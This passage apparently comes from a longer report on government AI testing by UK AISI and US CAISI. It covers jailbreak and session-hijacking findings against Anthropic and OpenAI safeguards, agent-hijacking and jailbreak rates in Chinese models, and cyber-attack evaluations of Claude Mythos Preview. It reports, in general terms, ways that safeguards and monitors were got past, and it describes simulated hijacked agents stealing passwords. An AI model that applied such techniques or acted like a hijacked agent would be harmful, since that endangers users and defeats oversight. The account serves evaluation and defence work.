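The Ada Lovelace Institute had argued since the spring that tests like these could not provide much assurance. In *Safety first?*, it mainly complained that the institutes tested models, while the public uses products. GPT-4 is a model, and ChatGPT is a product built on it, with its own instructions, filters and tools. A developer can change any of these after the test, and a small change may undo a safety feature. The Ada Lovelace Institute called this a risk of "bait-and-switch", in which testers examine one version and billions of people use another.

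It also argued that safety depends on where and how people use a system. The maker of a drug or an aircraft engine knows fairly well who will use it and under what conditions. A language model may be used in a homework app or a government office, and testing the model alone does not measure how it affects the people there. The institutes usually accessed models through the same kind of interface that software developers use, and could not examine the training data.

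This criticism is stronger for some purposes than for others. Testing the bare model is a sensible place to start when assessing whether it could help someone hack a network, because an attacker may get past whatever the product adds. Even then, the version tested matters, as the tool errors in the early version of o1 show. The joint reports are almost no help in deciding whether a hospital should let staff rely on an AI assistant.

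In July 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute published a longer study, *Under the radar?*, based on interviews with 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society. It concluded that even results showing potentially significant risks rarely led companies to slow down much, let alone stop. One interviewee said that some companies deliberately avoided tests so they couldn't be held accountable for flaws that came to light later. Another said that many companies ran tests without first deciding which results would be acceptable, which left executives to judge afterwards. Several interviewees gave an example of a delay, saying that OpenAI had held back GPT-4 for red-teaming and extra safeguards. However, that was the company's own decision about its own testing.

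Sixteen interviews are a small sample. They took place between January and April 2024, before the joint reports, and dealt mostly with tests by companies and private firms. Still, the two government reports that followed fit the pattern.

As a remedy, the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for laws that would compel developers to hand over models and training data, and would let UK AISI or other regulators block a release, much as medicines regulators can refuse to approve a drug. As an example of what legal powers can do, *Under the radar?* describes the US Federal Trade Commission's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used a racially biased facial recognition system. The commission made the company delete its facial recognition models and data, and banned it from using the technology for five years.

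In 2025, two companies changed their systems after government tests, although no regulator had ordered them to. This counts against the strong claim in *Safety first?* that a testing regime is meaningful only if the authorities can refuse approval.

### The safeguard tests of 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts of this work on the same day, 12 September 2025.

Anthropic had built what it calls Constitutional Classifiers to guard against jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave both institutes several early versions of these classifiers, on models including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Testing began before release and continued afterwards.

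Testers had much more access than an ordinary customer. They could use the model with none, some or all of its safeguards, so they could develop an attack on a less protected version and then try it on more protected ones. Anthropic gave them documents on how the safeguards worked, its list of known weaknesses and its detailed rules on forbidden content. Testers also had the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could see whether an attack was getting closer to succeeding.

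The institutes found inputs that misled the classifiers, disguised requests that the classifiers failed to recognise, and several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic says it patched the first group and improved its detection systems to deal with the disguised requests. It redesigned the structure of its safeguards after one universal jailbreak, because it decided that blocking that single attack would leave others of the same type working. When it published the post, it was still using another, recently found universal jailbreak to improve the system. The company does not say how long any of these repairs took or which institute found which flaw.

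OpenAI's work with CAISI addressed a different danger, that an attacker might take over an AI system while someone was using it. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and operates a computer for its user. The testers had early access to learn how the system worked, and then attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have controlled the computers available to the agent during a session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

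CAISI at first believed that the product's other protections made the two flaws useless to an attacker, but further work produced an attack that succeeded about half the time. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the initial mistake to OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI's post attributes it to CAISI.) Without a working attack, the flaws would have looked harmless, and OpenAI might have given them low priority. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day of hearing about them.

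That figure measures only the repair. CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent after its release, so users had been exposed since the launch. OpenAI does not give the date of the fix.

UK AISI worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers safeguard prototypes, helpful-only models and its internal rules on biology. It also let them read the reasoning of its monitor, a model that checks whether an answer is safe to show. For their tests, it switched off some protections, including the system that bans suspicious accounts.

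OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), dated 17 July, reports that UK AISI found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and repair. The first rounds used an older model, o3, and earlier safeguards, but all seven attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI says it patched all of them. Testing began in May, so the repairs took at most about eleven weeks, and some may have been much quicker. The card also says that OpenAI would give UK AISI the updated system for further testing, so it was published before UK AISI had finished checking the repairs.

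OpenAI said that by September it had received more than a dozen detailed reports from UK AISI. Some led OpenAI to change the product's code or settings, some to change how it enforced its rules, and others to train its classifiers further. According to the post, UK AISI also thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, a universal attack was still possible, but finding one took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have got a real attacker banned.

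This work answers part of the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint. CAISI attacked a released product. UK AISI tested the whole system, from the model's individual answers to the finished service, and found errors in the product's settings that testing the model alone would have missed. Neither institute measured how the product affected its users, which was the other part of the complaint.

### Why the companies could act on the safeguard findings

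A developer can't do much with a score of 45% on a set of hacking challenges. It could try to make the model worse at hacking, but customers use the same skills to find and repair flaws in their own software. It could delay the launch, but it would have to decide what to change in the meantime. A working attack on a safeguard is a much clearer problem, and engineers can use the attack to check their repair. OpenAI used UK AISI's universal jailbreaks to test whether its monitors were improving.

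OpenAI also had a "rapid remediation" team to deal with these reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards. According to the system card, the team might confirm that an attack worked, patch the automated systems, update the company's tests and decide whether the model needed more training. Most of this is ordinary engineering work and, unlike a change of launch date, does not need a meeting of senior executives.

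Regular contact made the findings easier to use. OpenAI and UK AISI met roughly once a week, and Anthropic was in daily contact with the testers during critical phases. The testers could find out when a fix failed and report it. OpenAI also built special versions of its system for UK AISI in response to earlier results. The contact has apparently continued, since OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 has a section on UK AISI's tests of its safeguards against hacking.

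Many of the repairs were probably also cheap. The company in the previous section's example ignored an alarm because a delay cost 10 and its own expected loss was only about 6.7. If a patch costs 1, the same company fixes the flaw, even though it still bears only a tenth of the damage. So when a repair is cheap, a company can act in the public interest without any change in its motives. Anthropic's redesign presumably cost much more than a patch, so it is better evidence that Anthropic took the testers seriously.

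But reproducibility and low cost can't be the whole explanation. In 2024 the institutes also found jailbreaks that worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and told Anthropic before the release, but no known repair followed. Those jailbreaks showed a weakness that people already expected every model to have. One difference is that by 2025 the companies had themselves decided that they needed strong safeguards in particular areas. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it had no definite proof that the model could help a beginner cause severe biological harm. Its own rules then required safeguards that reduced the risk sufficiently, and its system card describes preventing universal jailbreaks as the core of that work. A universal jailbreak from UK AISI was therefore direct evidence that OpenAI had not yet met its own standard.

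Because UK AISI had deep access, some of the repairs may have closed holes that no criminal would have found. Real attackers cannot read the monitor's reasoning or switch off the system that bans accounts, and OpenAI points out that some of UK AISI's discoveries would have been much harder for outsiders to make. Fixing these holes is still reasonable, because attackers have more time than testers and a company's internal documents can leak.

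### How much the companies' accounts prove

Nearly all the details of the 2025 fixes come from the companies that made them. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had in-depth access, including to non-public tools and safeguard details, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) also refers readers to the posts, but says the improvements were "made as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations".

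The companies could therefore choose which cases to report. Anthropic gave examples of flaws but no total. OpenAI wrote that "some" reports led to one kind of fix and "some" to another, so a few may have led to no fix. Neither post discusses a serious finding that the company chose to leave unfixed. The institutes had some reason to accept a flattering account, because they depend on the companies for access and need to show their own governments that the work is worthwhile. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) described OpenAI and Anthropic as building "cosier relationships" with the testing bodies, and reported worries in civil society that Google DeepMind was failing to keep its own safety commitments.

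Because of this selection, the posts can't be used to estimate how often a government finding leads to a repair. They are better evidence that it sometimes does. If that were false, the companies would have had to invent the repairs, and both institutes, whose staff knew what they had reported, publicly endorsed the posts. OpenAI had also disclosed the seven attacks in July, in a document that acknowledged the retest had not yet happened. CyberScoop quoted an outside researcher, Md Raz of New York University, who had found that commercial models were getting harder to jailbreak with each release. His finding is consistent with the companies' account, but he did not credit the institutes.

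It is also possible that someone else would have found the same flaws, since OpenAI had many other testers. Sixteen people with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions on ChatGPT Agent. Of these, 16 exceeded the company's risk thresholds, and OpenAI either patched each one or decided that the content was allowed. FAR.AI, a private research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the product and found three weaknesses that got past some but not all layers of protection. UK AISI's seven universal attacks look more serious, but UK AISI also had far more time and could see parts of the system that ordinary users could not. It is therefore unclear whether government expertise made the difference or whether a private firm with the same access would have done as well.

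Government testing counts as influencing a company if it led to a repair earlier than would otherwise have happened. The clearest case is the two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI called novel and fixed within a business day of the report. Someone else is unlikely to have reported the same two flaws that day. This is a credited result, with good reason to think the decision would have come later without CAISI's report. Anthropic's redesign was a larger change, but the case for government influence is a little weaker, because the company might have made the change anyway after its own testers or members of the public found similar attacks.

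A more serious objection is that fixing a flaw demands much less of a company than delaying a launch. Like the testers, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted safeguards that worked. A jailbreak is embarrassing, and a flaw that lets a stranger take over a customer's session could drive customers away. The repairs show that the companies acted on findings when it was in their interest, but they are much weaker evidence of what the companies would do if a test result threatened an important release.

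Neither company reported postponing anything because of the 2025 tests. OpenAI described its work with UK AISI as ongoing and not tied to any single launch. This means testers don't have to rush to finish before a release and can keep working on the product afterwards, but it also means the company can launch before it has their findings. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent with seven patches in place but before UK AISI's retest. It judged, perhaps correctly, that its safeguards had already reduced the risk sufficiently.

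## US evaluations of Chinese AI models

OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to the tests that led to their 2025 repairs, but CAISI tests Chinese models without partnering with their developers. The results are mainly for the US government and for companies choosing an AI model. In his AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, President Trump directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish its findings. CAISI rarely needs the developers' cooperation because most of these models are open-weight, which means it can download their weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

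By the end of July 2026, CAISI had published five evaluations covering seven models from three Chinese companies. Politicians and lawyers have cited these evaluations. But American agencies had started banning DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, months before the first evaluation was published. There is no public evidence that CAISI's results led to any restriction.

### What CAISI found

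CAISI published its first evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

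The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

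CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and then tested DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing reports, but two more evaluations followed in July. They were CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from the company formerly called Zhipu, and the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

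| Model | Published | Capability | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Best Chinese model so far, but behind leading US models | Heavily censored in Chinese, much less so in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months behind the US frontier | Cheaper than a comparable US model on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to a US model released 6 months earlier (4 months for hacking) | Resisted every publicly known hijacking attack |
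| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Well behind the best US models at hacking, ahead of GLM-5.2 | Safeguards did not stop it attempting cyber-attacks |

The Kimi K3 test included The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that takes a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In 41 tasks about exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which was running its own code on the target. The best American models did so in 20 of the 41 on average.

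UK AISI and CAISI published these results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Moonshot still had time to act on a warning, but it had no testing agreement with CAISI, and there is no sign that it changed its plans.

### The choices behind the comparisons

The 2025 claim that DeepSeek's models cost more than American ones is based on a comparison with a single American model. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that this model, GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. A comparison with a different American model could have given a different result.

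CAISI's V4 evaluation compares V4's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI ruled out every other American model because it performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the unit of text by which developers charge). CAISI compared the total cost of tasks that both models solved, which is fairer than comparing token prices because one model may use many more tokens for the same task. V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark. CAISI used the developers' own prices, so the comparison is most useful to customers of their online services. A company that hosts the model itself pays for hardware and electricity instead.

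The results depend on which version of each model CAISI tested. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, but used the American ones through online services. It had the American developers' extra safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off for the capability tests. They were on for the security tests, while the Chinese models had only the protections that came with the download. This comparison is reasonable for a company that plans to host a Chinese model without adding protections. It is less useful for a company that would add its own filters, and it doesn't cover what DeepSeek's app does with users' data. CAISI warns that tests of the Chinese developers' online services might give different results, especially on security.

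Some of the tests are private, which makes the results harder to check but also harder to game. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, DeepSeek's V4 scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished programming test, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The gap may be wider on PortBench because V4 learned from public problems during training, or because it is worse at the kind of work PortBench requires. As precautions, CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test to check that it was running the model properly.

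To estimate that V4 was eight months behind, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. It gives model *i* an ability θ and task *j* a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then checks when American models reached the same ability. On its scale, V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than 12 times V4's. But the formula gives each model only one ability score, and V4's results varied by subject. It beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but scored 17 percentage points lower on a test of abstract reasoning. Because CAISI gave its five subjects equal weight, the eight-month gap is an average that may not apply to any of them. The hacking results are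 more relevant to someone worried about cyber-attacks, and for GLM-5.2 they show a gap of four months instead of six.

The political test has a narrower problem in how it compares DeepSeek with American models. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* (2025) pointed out that CAISI had not included Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, which had produced misinformation and hateful language. The test also counted only Chinese Communist Party narratives, so it can show that DeepSeek's models repeat them more often, but not whether American models have their own biases.

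### Bans that came first

Most of the early restrictions on DeepSeek came too soon to have resulted from CAISI's work. The Pentagon, NASA and the Transportation Department all blocked it in January 2025 (FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened*). New York and Virginia banned it from government devices in February (Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*, 2025). In March, the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, told its staff not to use DeepSeek (PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Bans Use of DeepSeek on Government Devices*). In April, the House Select Committee on China suggested banning federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese AI models (Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'*).

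When CAISI published its evaluation that September, Axios quoted a reaction that it "confirms what people have long warned". Its role was probably to give people who already wanted restrictions numbers to support their case.

The broadest restriction came on 24 July 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, though it did not make the order public until October. The order also binds contractors with the relevant clauses in their contracts, who must check for DeepSeek products and report any they find within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The order does not apply to private use.

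IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) and MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* give DHS's reasons for the order. DeepSeek stores data in China, where the government can demand access to it, and researchers had found serious flaws in its iPhone app. DHS also warned that the models might contain malware and could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content. Neither article lists a CAISI test among the reasons.

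Most of these reasons concern DeepSeek's app and servers, which CAISI's tests of downloaded models do not cover. But the order also applies to other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models, which may run entirely on American computers. CAISI's hijacking results would have been a better argument for that part of the ban than data storage in China. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which recommended the order, may have seen the results without anyone mentioning them in public. On the scale used earlier, the order is an action that followed a test and fits its results, but there is no sign that the decision-maker credited them.

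### The proposals that officials dropped

The Trump administration also considered measures that would have affected private companies. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, citing Axios, describes three. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. In 2025, the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public advisory discouraging American companies from using Chinese models. The White House also considered an executive order allowing companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

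The administration dropped all three proposals after officials who feared they would stifle innovation won the argument. The security findings of September 2025 evidently did not persuade officials to keep the proposals, assuming they had the findings when they decided. Some of CAISI's later findings even support the case against a ban, since a ban costs American companies more if the Chinese models are good and cheap.

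Kimi K3's release in July 2026 restarted the debate over restrictions, days before UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, objected that restrictions would mainly benefit OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. As of mid-October, the government had not put the makers of Chinese open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

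Congress has used the test results more openly. On 20 November 2026, the chairmen of two House committees published a report on Chinese AI, and its foreword cites NIST's finding that Zhipu's newest model was the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). The chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, but Congress has not enacted any of their recommendations, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. One of the two committees had already proposed a procurement ban in April 2025.

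The argument for restrictions has changed even though the proposal has not. In 2025, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In 2026, the chairmen argued that Zhipu's model was dangerous because it was so capable. If someone would recommend a ban whether a model did well or badly, testing it has little value for their decision. Both weakness and capability can be dangerous, though. Banning Chinese models from federal systems helps protect users from a model that is easy to hijack, but it does little to protect everyone else from a model that is good at hacking, because criminals can still download the weights.

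Private buyers have moved in the opposite direction from the government. Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, averaged 11% in 2025 and stayed above 30% from February 2026, according to Straight Arrow News. CAISI's warnings may have slowed this growth, but they did not stop it. Some advisers use CAISI's results as evidence of how good Chinese models are. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* cites them to support its claim that the gap between the two countries' models is "months, not years". It also says CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Opus 4.6, but CAISI said this only about hacking.

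### How far to trust the results

CAISI has published facts that the developers had little reason to gather or share. Z.ai reported no results on hacking, hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own tests put it about two months behind. A Chinese government research institute, CAICT, also tests Chinese models and has found high risks in some, but it keeps most of the results anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The security company AppSOC also tested DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025 and advised businesses not to use it.

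On the other hand, CAISI has an interest in the outcome. NIST describes it as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and Lutnick announced the first evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models serve as the baseline, also voluntarily give CAISI access to their unreleased models. An agency in this position can favour its own side without falsifying anything, by choosing a flattering comparison model or putting the Chinese model's worst result in the headline.

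The 2026 evaluations are some evidence against strong bias. CAISI reported that V4 was usually cheaper than its American rival and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. Neither finding supports the claim that American AI dominates, so the individual scores seem more trustworthy than the 2025 headlines. Testing with UK AISI is a further check, because it has no duty to promote American companies. But the joint test covered only hacking, not cost or political content, where the choice of baseline matters most.

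## The UK test of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

UK AISI's most widely used result was also about hacking. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release, fearing that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Anthropic gave a group of large technology companies access for defensive work. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. UK AISI published its findings six days after the announcement. In 2024, the British and American institutes published their results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after its release.

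Anthropic had already restricted the model by the time UK AISI published, so the published result can't explain that decision. The result could still affect how ministers, regulators and companies prepared for similar models.

### The 32-step attack

The main test was The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network that UK AISI and CAISI later used to test Kimi K3. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the set-up. To steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, the model must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords and other credentials, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar software works. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The model works as an agent with the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

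UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the whole attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by UK AISI, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The institute also gave Mythos Preview shorter challenges, each with a hidden flag to find. It solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, when no model could solve any at that level before April 2025. But it failed to complete a second network simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control equipment. This failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack such equipment, because the model got stuck earlier, on ordinary office computers.

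The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, so the test did not measure whether it could break in from outside. The simulated networks were also easier targets than many real ones. UK AISI wrote that they "lack security features that are often present", including "active defenders and defensive tooling". The model faced no penalty for setting off alerts, whereas a real company might notice the intruder partway through the attack and disconnect the machine. UK AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. The institute could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

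Later research on more realistic networks suggests that these missing defences matter. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), leading AI systems completed a fair share of the attacks, but their results varied when the researchers repeated a test. When the network had defences, the systems also set off honeypots, which are decoys meant to expose intruders, and left warning signs.

### What ten attempts can support

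UK AISI repeated the test within weeks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model would succeed. One way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which gives a range of plausible success rates. If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of *n* attempts, the interval is

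$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With *z* = 1.96, the method gives a range that contains the true rate about 95% of the time.

| Model | Finished The Last Ones | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

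The intervals overlap a lot. If the two Mythos versions were equally good and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, the newer version would still get six or more of the nine by luck nearly one time in five. Completing Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved. The three full successes are also fairly weak evidence that the April version was better than Opus 4.6. If the two were equally good, it would get all three by luck about one time in ten. The average number of steps is more informative here because it also counts progress made in failed attempts.

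GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview had the same score but may not have been equally capable. One could have a true success rate of 15% and the other 50%, and both could still succeed in three out of ten runs. Running the test 100 times would narrow the 95% confidence interval for a 30% success rate to about 22–40%, but each run can use up to 100 million tokens.

The exact rate may not matter much to a network's defenders, because an attacker who can keep trying only needs to succeed once. Even at 11%, the low end of the interval, ten independent attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

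The interval reflects only chance variation between repeated attempts at the same test on the same simulated network. Even with more attempts, hospitals and banks would not know how the model would perform against their own systems.

### The trend in cyber tasks

UK AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving at hacking, using a separate set of short, self-contained tasks. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, in this case 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, so it would succeed at four out of five similar tasks that take an expert that long.

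To find the trend, UK AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. If the time horizon is now *H* and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be

$$H(t) = H \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of tasks AI models could do, measured by how long they take an expert, was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. If models can now do one-hour tasks, the slower rate means they could do tasks of just under three hours a year from now, and the faster rate means almost six hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted. The institute could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

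Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were close to the limit of what these tasks could measure. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though UK AISI had limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, models succeed so often that UK AISI cannot calculate their time horizons. The expert times are also uncertain, because UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

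The February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out. Data from METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, gives a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. Both checks make it more likely that progress is fast, but UK AISI warns that the curve is not a prediction and can't show how models will perform against defended systems.

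A trend is more useful than a single score for slow decisions, such as replacing a bank's old software, because a score from April soon goes out of date. Mythos Preview improved within weeks without a new product launch. Restricting one model also helps only for a limited time. If the 4-to-7-month lag UK AISI measured for open-weight models applied to Mythos Preview, a comparable model would be available to download between August and November 2026. Kimi K3 fully completed The Last Ones once in July, which suggests this timing was plausible but doesn't show that Kimi K3 was as good as Mythos Preview.

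### Warnings from ministers and regulators

Ministers had the result before the public did. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat as Bank of England* reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, revealed that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated networks. He added, "We've taken action based on our findings." If he had said what the action was, his statement would be fourth-level evidence on this report's scale, which is a decision-maker crediting the result. Because he didn't, nobody can check whether the government would have taken it anyway.

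On 15 April, two days after UK AISI published its evaluation, technology secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis wrote to business leaders. In their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), they said UK AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. They asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, get certified under the government's Cyber Essentials scheme, follow the NCSC's advice and sign up for its free warning service.

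This is fourth-level evidence, because the ministers gave the test as a reason for writing. But they also cited Anthropic's announcement and OpenAI's expansion of access to its hacking models. They acknowledged that their advice was the same as for ordinary cyber threats, and The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic* noted that much of the advice repeated earlier guidance. The test probably affected the letter's timing and tone more than its advice.

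The letter also left out some important details. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every 4 months, compared with every 8 months previously. UK AISI later published an estimate for February of 4.7 months, which covered only the length of narrow hacking tasks that models could complete. The ministers may have had a newer estimate that included Mythos Preview. Even so, a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. The ministers also omitted UK AISI's warning that its simulated networks had no active defenders, though a small company with weak defences might not have needed that warning.

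Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services on 21 April. Its letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), linked to UK AISI's evaluation but called the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws, where the ministers had written "substantially". Black told the operators to assess the risks from frontier AI and take appropriate action under their existing security duties, and said Ofcom would check on their progress. The letter is also fourth-level evidence. It may have had more effect than the ministers' letter because its recipients have legal duties and Ofcom promised to follow up, but Black cited the ministers' letter as well as the test.

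The NCSC's role is harder to assess because it was already working with UK AISI, and the two had published joint advice on using AI for cyber defence before the Mythos results came out. Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, published a blog post alongside the ministers' letter. A week later he told Sky News that models such as Mythos were "warning shots" (Manthorpe, 2026, *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*). He wanted organisations to act with "10 times urgency" but did not consider AI a national security threat at that point, because the models were exposing more weaknesses rather than inventing new kinds of attack. Horne's statements came after the test result and were consistent with it, which puts them at the third level.

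The government's spending is also third-level evidence. In May, the technology department announced £90 million of new funding for cyber resilience in its cyber security newsletter and invited companies to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge (DSIT, 2026). Governments plan budgets well in advance, so the funding may have been unrelated to a test published five weeks earlier.

Business groups helped the warning reach more companies. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) passed it on to technology companies the day after the ministers sent it, and *Building cyber resilience*, from the employers' group CBI, passed it on to CBI members. Neither publication shows that a company patched its systems sooner or spent more on defence.

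### Banks and financial regulators

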